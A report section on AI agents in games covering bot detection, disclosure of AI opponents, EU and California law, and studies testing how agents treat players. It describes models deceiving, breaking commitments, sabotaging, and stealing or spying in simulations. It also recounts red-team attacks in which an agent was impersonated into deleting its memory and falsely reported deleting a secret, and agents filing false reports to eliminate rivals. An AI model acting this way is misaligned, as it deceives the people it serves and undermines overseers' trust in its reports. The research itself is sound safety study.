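The site has mixed incentives to stop bots. Bots keep tables busy, and the site may collect a fee from every pot they play. But people who keep losing eventually leave, so a site that tolerates bots risks losing the customers it depends on.

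### Catching bots from their behaviour

Operators can look for bots by studying account behavior. In an online world, suspicious signs include sessions that last for days, routes that repeat almost exactly, and a steady flow of goods to one account that gives nothing back. In poker, they can compare how long accounts take to act and how often they bet in similar situations. People vary from day to day, so accounts that all make nearly identical choices may be running the same program.

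None of these signs is conclusive. A bot's owner can add random pauses and detours, while a dedicated person may gather herbs for hours along the same efficient route. Friends who learned poker from the same course may play alike. An operator that flags every account that looks slightly mechanical will accuse many human players, but waiting for overwhelming evidence will let more bots continue.

Even an accurate detector can make many false accusations when bots are rare. Suppose a game has 100,000 accounts, of which 2,000 are bots. A detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags only 1% of the people:

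| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 1,800 | 200 |
| People | 980 | 97,020 |

The detector classifies 98.8% of accounts correctly, but 980 of the 2,780 it flags, or about 35%, belong to people. If the operator banned every flagged account automatically, hundreds of people could lose characters and property they had built up over years.

A second check can reduce wrongful bans. If human reviewers cleared 90% of the wrongly flagged people and confirmed 95% of the flagged bots, the operator would ban 1,710 bots and 98 people. It would miss 90 more bots than before, but about 95% of its bans would be correct. An appeal process could help some of those 98 people if the operator told them enough about the evidence to answer it.

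The number of accounts an operator bans doesn't show how well its detection works. The total can rise because the detector has improved, there are more bots, or the operator has become less careful about accusing people. Owners can also replace banned accounts, so hundreds of bans may involve only one person. Estimates of how many bots remain and how many bans the operator later reversed would be more informative.

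## Should players be told which participants are AI?

Players should know before they join a match that an opponent may be an AI, and they should be able to refuse. Researchers can still run a blind test on those terms, as DeepMind did with its StarCraft II agent AlphaStar in 2019. Meta told the people who played against Cicero, its Diplomacy agent, much less, partly because people may treat a known machine differently. Later experiments found that they sometimes do. Since August 2026, EU law has required game companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious.

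### How three research agents met the public

Cicero played on webDiplomacy, which told users in a general notice that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI agents. Meta did not tell Cicero's opponents that their own game included one. Bakhtin and colleagues write that after the experiments ended, they informed all participants, asked for consent to publish people's conversations with Cicero, and offered ways to contact the team. During play, software removed personal details from messages before Cicero read them.

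Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* reports that players found out about Cicero after the game ended. Bakhtin and colleagues' wording suggests that Meta instead waited until all the experiments were over, in which case someone who played in August 2022 may not have known until October. The 82 players filled 240 seats over 40 games, so on average they played against Cicero about three times each.

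AlphaStar played on StarCraft II's public ranking ladder in Europe. Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* explains that a pop-up window in the game asked players whether they wanted to take part, and that they could change their answer at any time. The notice said that AlphaStar would play anonymously, that matches would affect players' ratings as usual, and that DeepMind would use recordings of the matches in its research. It did not say when or how often AlphaStar would play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that most players opted in and that AlphaStar faced only those who had.

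Players discovered AlphaStar while it was competing anonymously. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that they noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In recordings of the matches, they saw actions that would be extremely difficult for a person. DeepMind stopped that round of testing while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, then switched regularly between several accounts.

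OpenAI, by contrast, openly presented OpenAI Five, its agent for the team game Dota 2, as an AI. It described OpenAI Five as an agent that people could "knowingly interact with", and for four days in April 2019 anyone could register to play in an event called Arena. Players signed up through their accounts on the games platform Steam and chose whether to play with or against the agent, according to Rappler (2019).

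| | Cicero, 2022 | AlphaStar, 2019 | OpenAI Five, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before play | General notice on the website | Pop-up in the game | Public announcement |
| Consent to play | Not requested for the particular game | Opt-in | Registration |
| Identity during play | Hidden | Hidden | Open |
| Debriefing | Individual, with a request for consent to publish | No individual debriefing described; recordings published | Not needed |

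These arrangements partly reflect what each team wanted to learn. DeepMind wanted a rating from ordinary matches, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly. OpenAI wanted to find such weaknesses, so it helped that players knew they were playing an AI and could return with a new plan. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five lost only 42 competitive games, 10 of them to the same team. Being open about the AI evidently didn't keep people away, since the event drew 30,937 people, who also played 35,466 cooperative games, nearly five times the number of competitive ones.

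### Why Meta kept Cicero's identity secret

Bakhtin and colleagues say they did not tell Cicero's opponents it was an AI because they wanted to see how well it could pass as human. They also expected players who knew to favour it or turn against it, which would distort the results.

In an earlier experiment with a version of Diplomacy that has no messages, players knew each game contained one bot and six humans, and they tried to identify and eliminate the bot, Noam Brown told Popular Science. They had a lot of trouble identifying it, and it finished first in the league.

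A known bot is particularly vulnerable in Diplomacy because several players can attack it together. If two neighbours invade it only because it is a bot, its score is a poor measure of how well it plays. Announcing that one unnamed player is an AI can also make the game worse for the humans. Players who hunted for the bot often couldn't tell it from anyone else, so some of them may have attacked a person by mistake.

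The other reason is weaker. Brown said the team knew Cicero wasn't ready to pass as human if players questioned it. The blind games could therefore show only whether players with no particular reason to be suspicious would notice a machine, which is a much easier test.

Meta also had other ways to learn how strong Cicero was besides hiding it. Cicero won most of Wongkamjan and colleagues' later games, in which players knew from the start that they would face AIs. Those games included several copies of Cicero, so they don't show how a single copy would have done in Meta's league if players had known it was a bot. But Meta could have asked players in advance to join a pool of blind games, as DeepMind had done three years earlier.

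### Do people cooperate less with a known AI?

The best-known evidence that disclosure has a drawback comes from *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019). In it, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

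About half the participants played with another person and half with a bot that used a learning algorithm called S++. The researchers told some people the truth about their partner and lied to the rest:

| Actual partner | Believed it was human | Believed it was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Bot | 160 people | 188 people |

This design separates the effect of a partner's behaviour from the effect of its label. Overall, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, so S++ was slightly better at encouraging cooperation. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less with any partner they believed was a bot, which was enough to cancel out the bot's advantage.

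The label made no statistically significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even when partners had made the same choices. The bot, S++, tracks its expected payoff and becomes less likely to seek mutual cooperation as that payoff falls. Its expected payoff became lower with people who knew it was a bot, so prejudice against machines could make a learning agent less cooperative.

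The researchers also told 190 people that they were dealing with a bot but would do better to treat it as a human. They behaved much like people who hadn't received this advice.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with a language model in a larger experiment. Of the 3,552 people recruited, 2,905 played five short economic games. ChatGPT made some decisions on behalf of participants, who received the resulting payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 49% of the time when ChatGPT decided for their partner and 56% when the partner decided. In a trust game, 62% trusted ChatGPT's decision and 74% trusted a person's.

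When participants did not know whether ChatGPT or a person had made the decision, they treated their partner about as well as they treated a known human, even though they expected other people to hand decisions to the AI. This is encouraging for an arrangement like AlphaStar's, in which players know that an AI may be present but not which opponent it is. It doesn't rule out a hunt for the AI like the one in Diplomacy, because these were two-player games, in which nobody could gain by identifying the AI and getting others to attack it.

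### Newer experiments with agents that can talk

Recent studies suggest that people who know they are playing with an AI may cooperate with it as much as with a person if they can talk to it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with another person or with GPT-5.2, which they knew was an AI. If both players cooperated, each earned 30 points, and if both defected, each earned 17. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing.

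After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could each expect 5 × 30 = 150 points. A player who defected in the first round against a partner who then never cooperated again could expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Cooperation was therefore worthwhile with a partner who would retaliate, but a player still had to believe that the partner would start by cooperating.

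People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to it and in 84% when they could chat before each game. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85%. With chat before every round, people cooperated about eight percentage points less with another human than with the AI, although the difference was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. The AI usually began by cooperating and rarely defected first, so one conversation was enough to establish what it would do.

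This experiment shows that people who know they are dealing with a machine can still cooperate with it most of the time. Because no participants played with a human without chatting, it can't show whether people cooperate less with a silent AI than with a silent human.

Talking to people is not always enough to get them to cooperate with AI agents. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner and an exchange of messages beforehand. The researchers gave each language-model agent a selfish, cooperative or fair personality. The fair agents balanced their own interests against the common good, with slightly more weight on their own.

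People who knew they were playing with AIs cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with humans. They cooperated less with the selfish agents, and also less with the cooperative agents, even though those agents kept their promises. Participants who met the cooperative agents disagreed about whether others would return the kindness or take advantage of it. The main results were the same when the researchers did not tell people what kind of partner they had.

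The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. This isn't a good reason to build agents that lie, because the comparison combines agents with different personalities. People may have been responding to another difference, such as the agents' willingness to stand up for themselves.

Labels may also matter less in a larger group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied 236 people in groups of three humans and one bot. The researchers labelled the bot as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. A player who contributed one token got back only 0.375, but the group gained half a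 token.

The label made no detectable difference to how much people contributed, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 5 tokens. But players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell how much the AI had contributed. The setup resembles a guild's shared treasury more than a game of Diplomacy, where everyone can see who attacked whom.

Hiding which participants are bots can make a group more cooperative, but it doesn't do so reliably. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) describes research in which a few undercover bots that always cooperated made groups more cooperative, particularly when the bots were spread widely through a network. Groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of humans. In another study, hidden cooperative bots made no difference.

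How much disclosure reduces cooperation therefore seems to depend on what the agent does and whether people can talk to it and see its individual choices. None of these experiments followed a real gaming community over months. They also measured cooperation for small payments, while many players care more about rank, property or friendship.

### Why players have a claim to know

In Cicero's league, people spent hours in private conversation with what they thought was another person. Meta didn't let them choose whether to play with an AI. Some might have been happy to help with research, while others might have wanted to spend their evening with people.

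Hidden agents also raise questions of fairness. Cicero won points in its league that would otherwise have gone to human players. Losing to AlphaStar on the StarCraft ladder lowered a player's rating, but only for players who had agreed to this. DeepMind also limited how fast AlphaStar could act and how much of the map it could see, and a professional player on the team judged AlphaStar very fair under these limits. Without them, a player might reasonably mistake a hidden AI for a human who is cheating.

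Secrecy can damage trust in a community even after the agent has left. A player who learns that last month's ally was an AI may wonder whether this month's ally is one too. The damage is likely to be greater if the operator lied, as Papaya did when customers asked about its bots. Players who agree to a blind trial have less reason to feel betrayed, because they know an opponent might be an AI.

In a persistent world, it is also much more useful for players to learn that a new neighbour is an AI early on than to find out later. By then, they may have lent it tools, given it a key or spent weeks building beside it.

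### Is it enough to tell people afterwards?

Meta's debriefing corrected people's false belief about their opponent and gave them some control over the publication of their conversations. This is better than never telling them, but agreeing to have a conversation published is not the same as agreeing to have it with an AI. A person who would have refused to play could not get the time back or undo the result, and Meta's published scores covered all 40 games.

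A debriefing is most defensible when the deception was brief, little was at stake and the researchers had no practical way to ask players first. Cicero's games were voluntary and had no cash stakes like those Papaya's customers paid, so the harm was probably small for most players. But the league lasted nearly two months, and DeepMind had already shown that researchers could ask first.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues explain that a machine can't ask its partner for permission to pass as human at the start of each match, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. They argue that people would have to agree in advance on a policy that lets machines hide their nature in certain circumstances. They compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, where the judges accept that they won't know who is playing.

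AlphaStar's opt-in was a policy of this kind. Each player decided once for all matches during the trial and could withdraw later. A general notice on a website is much weaker, since people may never read it and can't easily tell which games it applies to.

Secrecy becomes harder to justify as the stakes rise. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt responded to Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' study by saying he hoped people would have a right to know they are dealing with an AI in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. That would include games played for money and AI companions that people become attached to. A strategy match could remain an exception if the players agree not to be told which participants are AI.

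### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with one. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that these transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard, people must know by the first interaction at the latest, so telling players only in a debriefing afterwards would be too late.

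The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments from July 2026, delayed some other parts of the Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it also gave companies with older systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, sound and images. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* confirms that this delay never applied to the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The marking deadline has also passed, but only software can read these marks, so they don't show players which participants are AI.

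Under the EU AI Act, a company doesn't have to tell people they are interacting with an AI if that is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* says companies should judge this from the point of view of an average person who is reasonably well informed and observant, and should interpret the exception narrowly. Chambers' *Same NPC, different rules* reports that the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI characters in a single-player game, which may be obvious enough to need no further notice.

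The exception is harder to use in a multiplayer game, where a character on the screen could be a person. Players who recruited the talking Darth Vader in Fortnite presumably knew he wasn't human. But players could mistake an AI teammate with an ordinary username for a person, and a general warning that some players may be AIs probably wouldn't tell them when they were interacting with one.

It is less clear whether the rule covers an agent that never talks, such as a silent opponent in a shooter. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the guidelines include AI companions but leave out recommendation systems, which don't exchange information with people in a conversational or responsive way. A silent opponent does respond to the player, but only through its moves. Very simple scripts may also fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system.

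The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. An agent like Cicero might qualify, so the law may require more disclosure from a commercial game developer than from a research team.

Article 50 has a separate rule for systems that read people's emotions or sort them by physical traits. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives the example of a pop-up notice that could appear before the start of a game that captures a player's expressions. Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL.

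### What California's laws cover

California's bot disclosure law, SB 1001, was enacted in 2018. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot avoids liability. The law does not require disclosure of an AI opponent that is only playing to win.

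California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly say that it is artificial. The operator must also remind users known to be children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

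The law exempts video game characters that can only give replies related to the game. They must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on other subjects unrelated to the game. Language models can't easily meet this standard because they may talk about almost anything unless filters stop them.

A character that fails this test is a companion chatbot only if it can also sustain a relationship. Fortnite's AI characters are less likely to meet that requirement because they forget everything after each round. PUBG Ally comes closer to meeting it because it can remember a player's name and preferences.

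The table gives a likely reading of how these laws apply to common cases. No court decision is available to settle the doubtful ones.

| Case | EU Article 50 | California bot law | California companion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI that chats from a human player's seat | Covered | Only if it deceives people to sell something or influence a vote | Only if it can sustain a relationship |
| Talking character supplied by the game | Covered unless obvious | Same limit | Exempt if it can only discuss the game |
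| AI teammate that remembers the player | Covered unless obvious | Same limit | Possible if it can discuss other subjects |
| Silent scripted bot in a cash tournament | Doubtful | Arguable if it poses as human to sell entries | Not covered |
| Research agent in a free strategy game | Probably exempt | Not covered | Unlikely |

Laws written around AI and conversation can miss scripted bots. Papaya's bots, which didn't talk, misled paying customers more seriously than many talking characters could.

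### Labels on persistent platforms

Platforms can set stricter rules than the law does, but Roblox's and Epic's general rules about being honest with players don't specify how to label an AI that looks like another player.

Second Life, a virtual world open since 2003, lets owners of automated accounts register them as "scripted agents" and leaves registered accounts out of the visitor counts that help places appear in its search results. The label stays with the account, so it suits a persistent world better than a notice at the start of a match. But it relies on owners to declare their bots, and owners who use bots to inflate visitor counts or deceive other players have good reason not to.

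## How can an agent's conduct toward players be tested?

Anyone testing how an agent treats players has to decide what counts as mistreatment, whether the agent should face real or simulated people, and whether to test it before release or in live play. Most recent tests use written definitions of mistreatment and simulated opponents, which make them cheap and easy to repeat. These tests can show that an agent will lie or cheat under particular conditions, but not how often it would do so to real people.

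### Written definitions or expert judgement

With a written definition, testers can judge thousands of games by the same standard, but they will miss any mistreatment that the definition leaves out. Experts can recognise a foul that nobody thought to define, as the racing stewards did with GT Sophy. But experts are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree.

Fig, the system that Gu and colleagues published in October 2026, works mainly from a user's definition of a behaviour in ordinary language. It picks suitable games from a catalogue of 135 text games or writes new ones, then changes the rules, the opponents or the player's instructions to make the behaviour tempting. In one auction, a player has 100 coins to spend on three items, and the original game rejects bids that add up to more than 100. Fig's version checks each bid separately, so a player can bid 70 coins on each of two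 items. Models tried to exploit the auction in 13 of 15 games with this loophole and 2 of 15 without it.

In the main test, five models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8 Max Prime, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7) each played 204 scenarios three times. The researchers left out Claude because it refused to take part in some scenarios. The instructions told the models to play to win and did not mention an evaluation. Another model, GPT-6-Luna, judged the transcripts using a fixed definition of each behaviour.

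| Behaviour | Scenarios | Games with an attempt | Change from the original game, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 50 | 79.6% | +14.7 (−2.7 to 35.1) |
| Exploitation | 28 | 30.3% | +20.0 (1.1 to 44.4) |
| Deception | 31 | 54.8% | +5.9 (−4.5 to 17.6) |
| Covert coordination | 24 | 13.3% | −0.2 (−4.3 to 3.8) |
| Betrayal | 38 | 49.7% | +9.4 (−15.2 to 31.9) |
| Sabotage | 33 | 43.1% | +16.0 (2.0 to 32.0) |

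Fig chose and altered the games to encourage deception, so these percentages don't mean that models deceive others in half of all games. The last column is more informative, but it covers only the 60 or so scenarios that had a comparable original. Fig's changes clearly increased exploitation and sabotage, but the results for deception and betrayal are too uncertain to show an effect. The average attempt rate also rose from 47.3% to 57.1% when the researchers told models to explore the game for useful strategies.

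Fig counts deception only if a player keeps up a false story over several turns, so it would miss an agent that lied once about an unguarded gate. Reviewers often could not tell whether a model was misbehaving or playing normally. In one game, a model misread the number of players in a location as a score and wrongly concluded that an ally had betrayed it.

The models played against scripts, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5), or a combination of the two, but never against humans, who only reviewed the results. Two reviewers agreed on whether a model had attempted the behaviour in 17 of 20 cases from the catalogue games and 23 of 29 from the new ones. The automatic judge agreed with a human in 49 of 57 and 48 of 54 cases, so it agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other.

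### Comparing private plans with public promises

In the Diplomacy experiments, people could mark their own messages as lies, but Cicero couldn't. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) instead asked each agent to write a private plan before it made a public announcement. The agents then saw each other's announcements and chose their actions. The paper called a broken commitment premeditated if the announcement had already differed from the private plan.

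Every player was a language model: GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6. They played six games in groups of five, with ten rounds per game. After each round, the agents rated how much they trusted one another, and they saw these ratings when making their next plan. The researchers ran 126 combinations of game and group 20 times each, producing about 126,000 decisions.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In groups of identical models, Claude never broke its commitments in one game but broke them 61.9% of the time in another. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. A tester who tried only one game could therefore conclude that a model was mostly honest or mostly dishonest, depending on the game. In the games with the most broken commitments, agents had planned more than 90% of the breaches in advance.

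Some broken commitments hurt no one. In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal, but they all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. GPT-5.2 usually promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. Llama broke its commitments just as often, but it announced an expensive order and then chose a cheap one. The Llama players averaged 2.99 points per round, compared with 2.00 for the GPT-5.2 players.

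Behaviour also changed over repeated rounds. Claude broke every commitment in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of commitments in the first round and between 33% and 38% by the fifth. A single-round test would have overstated how often Claude broke commitments over a longer game and understated how often GPT-5.2 did.

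Results from mixed groups suggest how a trusting person might fare. When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma, Llama averaged 0.02 points per round and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama tended to believe announcements and order cheap meals, while the others ordered expensive ones. The gap lasted all ten rounds. A person might stop trusting the others after the first bill, but the study didn't test this because it included no people.

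The private plans are useful evidence, but a model's written plan may not reflect what determines its choice. The prompt also contained separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate how often deployed systems deceive.

### Competing with simulated humans for food

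*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model would mistreat people to survive. The model controlled a robot in an isolated town with two simulated humans, one of whom owned the robot. The paper describes these humans in one place as following fixed rules and in another as controlled by GPT-4o.

Each character started with 15 units of food and needed to eat three a day to stay healthy. Characters could get more food only from each other. The researchers ran the simulation three times for each model and automatically checked the logs for offences such as theft, deception and spying.

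DeepSeek-R1 committed an average of 4.33 violations per run, of which 3.67 were spying. Spying was a broad category, and in one example the robot watched its owner and looked for chances to get extra food. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.67 violations and o4-mini 0.33, while GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo had none, and no robot stole anything.

The lack of violations is weak evidence of good character because the robots were bad at the game. GPT-4o's robot had no need to rob anyone. It died after an average of two days with 12 of its 15 units of food left, apparently because it didn't eat enough.

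A second experiment created a clearer conflict by giving the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the other human 100. The researchers recorded only the robot's plan for the first day, ten times for each of three models. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations, including 17 thefts, while o4-mini's contained two thefts and DeepSeek-V3's contained none. When the researchers added an instruction to behave ethically, all the violations disappeared.

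Instructions could also make behaviour much worse. In another version of the experiment, each model committed between 181 and 244 violations when given a prompt designed to override its safeguards, and none without that prompt. Even under the ordinary prompt, the robot was told that avoiding death was always its top priority and that it could rob or steal. The experiment therefore shows how strongly these older models responded to instructions, but provides little evidence of how an agent would treat people under a game's normal instructions.

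### Can simulated people replace real ones?

The best evidence on simulated people comes from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared how 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining. The simulated customers also rated the agents more generously than people did. On a scale where 100 meant a perfect match with human behaviour, outcomes and ratings, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

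Simulated players may not react as people do, which is a serious problem for testing how agents treat human players. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet started dismantling someone's house in Minecraft, the owner noticed and told it to stop. A simulated player might have gone to find another house, and the test would have missed the objection and the agent's response.

Simulations can make an agent look worse as well as better, which makes it harder to correct for their errors. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o shopping agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers but only 39.0% with Americans.

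The agent's success rate also varied with the model playing the customer, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. With human customers, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulations predicted its results less accurately for the second group. Testing a game only with simulated players could therefore fail to reveal that an agent misunderstands some people more than others.

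Still, simulations can sometimes predict results fairly well. Zhou and colleagues compared the agent's success with real and simulated customers at different levels of difficulty. With GPT-4o playing the customer, the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. GPT-4o imitated people's writing poorly, but this didn't greatly change whether the agent finished its task.

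Games provide similar evidence. Cicero broke its word to copies of itself about a quarter less often per message than it did to people, so a test using only copies would have given roughly the right rate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a few bots that behaved partly at random helped people coordinate. Mathematical models also predict that a few simple agents can have a large effect on a group.

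GT Sophy is evidence that simulated players can be poor substitutes for people, since racing against its own copies left it unprepared for a person who braked early. Han and colleagues argue that people and AI systems can behave alike for different reasons. If so, a simulated player that matches people in one game may stop matching them when the rules change.

An agent may also change its behaviour if it thinks its opponent is another AI. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) tests this by giving models the same number-guessing game but telling them in one version that they are playing humans and in another that they are playing other AI models. Testers could make the same comparison for an agent's promises or its use of other players' property.

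If an agent mistreats simulated players, that is a good reason to investigate it further, because it has shown that it can behave that way. Finding no mistreatment is less conclusive, since the simulated players may never have created a situation in which the agent would mistreat someone.

### What real people can find

The two-week study in *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, shows what real people can add to a test, though it did not take place in a game. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with six language-model agents on live Discord chat servers and by email, and tried to make them fail. The agents had lasting memories, email accounts and control of their own virtual computers.

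One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a constitution for its server, and kept edit access to it. The researcher later added a list of banned members with invented offences, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it. On a game's community server, players who had done nothing wrong could lose contact with their teammates this way.

Another researcher impersonated Ash's owner by copying the owner's display name. In the original channel, Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory files. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so a tester who stopped after the first few attempts would have thought Ash was safe from impersonation.

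Some agents also gave false reports of their work. One researcher asked an agent named Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. With the researcher's approval, Ash wiped its local email setup instead, then said the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the message in the online mailbox and had to reinstall the email software.

The agents resisted other attacks. One refused more than 14 versions of a request that used fake signs of authority, and Ash refused to forge an email from someone else's address. Shapira and colleagues documented 11 cases of failure, which is strong evidence that these failures can happen. They did not try to estimate how often failures occur, and the study doesn't show how common they would be among ordinary users. The testers were AI researchers trying to break the agents, not typical players, and the setup went against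 the software's advice not to let untrusted people message the agents.

### Before release or in live play

Before release, developers can repeat a situation, change one detail and stop the agent without any player losing property. The GT Sophy team caught its agents' crashes this way before their first public event. People can also take part at this stage. One proposal is to have them play Minecraft beside an agent and see whether the game is still fun.

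However, developers can't predict everything the public will try. Players got Fortnite's talking Darth Vader to swear during his first morning in the game, despite Epic's filters. Live play also shows how an agent behaves after weeks in the same world. But players suffer the consequences of any failure, and developers may hear only about the problems that players notice and report.

A sensible compromise is to start with a small group of players who have agreed to take part, keep detailed logs and make sure the operator can undo any damage. Testers also need to collect complaints fairly, because hostile players or agents can abuse a reporting system.

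### When agents can report each other

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt studied this abuse in three simulations. Agents competed to attract votes for social media posts, win users for a chatbot service or catch fish from a shared lake. All the participants were language models, including the users who voted. Half the agents in each simulation were meant to follow the rules, and half were bad actors. The researchers had either told the bad actors to win at all costs or trained them on unrelated material, such as harmful medical advice and insecure code.

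In the simplest system, any agent could report another, which immediately removed it from the simulation. Bad actors trained on bad advice and code used false reports to remove competitors, even though their training included nothing about reporting. In the social media and chatbot simulations, good agents were removed almost as fast as these bad actors. In rare cases, the bad actors also sent messages threatening competitors or urging other agents to report them.

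The fishing simulation was different because overfishing hurt everyone. There, the bad actors trained on unrelated material mostly reported agents that were breaking the rules, but those told to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

The researchers compared five reporting systems in 12 settings. A score of 1 in the table means a system separated bad agents from good ones no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

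| Response to a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the target | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check it, and remove the reporter if it is false | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Give more weight to reporters with a good record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Do the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters worked very well against agents that filed many false reports, but it also punished good agents for honest mistakes. The system with growing penalties had the best score in only four of the 12 settings, but it was the most dependable, ranking first or second in 11 of them. It calculates a reporter's reputation as:

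Reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of reports that proved valid, f is the number that proved false, and k sets the size of the penalty. A new agent starts at 2/3, or about 0.67. With k at 3, an agent with nine valid reports and one false one has a reputation of 11/15, or about 0.73, while an agent with four valid and four false reports has a reputation of 6/37, or about 0.16. The system checks a target only when the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to at least 0.67, so five agents with a reputation of 6/37 would have to report a target to trigger a check.

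A game could use the same method to limit false reports from people and agents. But Ye and Steinhardt mainly measured which agents their systems removed, so the results don't show whether the threat of a report makes the remaining agents behave better. Real players might also organise false reports more skilfully than these agents did.

### How many clean sessions are enough?

Even a good test can miss rare harm if it is too short. Suppose an agent seriously mistreats someone in a fraction p of sessions, and the sessions are independent, meaning that what happens in one doesn't affect the others. The chance of seeing no incidents in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test, testers can set this chance at 5%:

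(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

None of the 28 people in Microsoft's Minecraft quest study encountered harmful language from the characters, as far as the researchers knew. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful sessions is about 10.1%, or 10.7% using the approximation 3/28. The study therefore can't rule out a rate near 10%, because if one session in ten had contained harmful language, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in 28 sessions.

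Testers would need about 3,000 clean sessions to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 1,000. A single incident in 3,000 sessions would raise the bound to about 1 in 630. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a popular game, because a million sessions a day would then produce 1,000 incidents a day.

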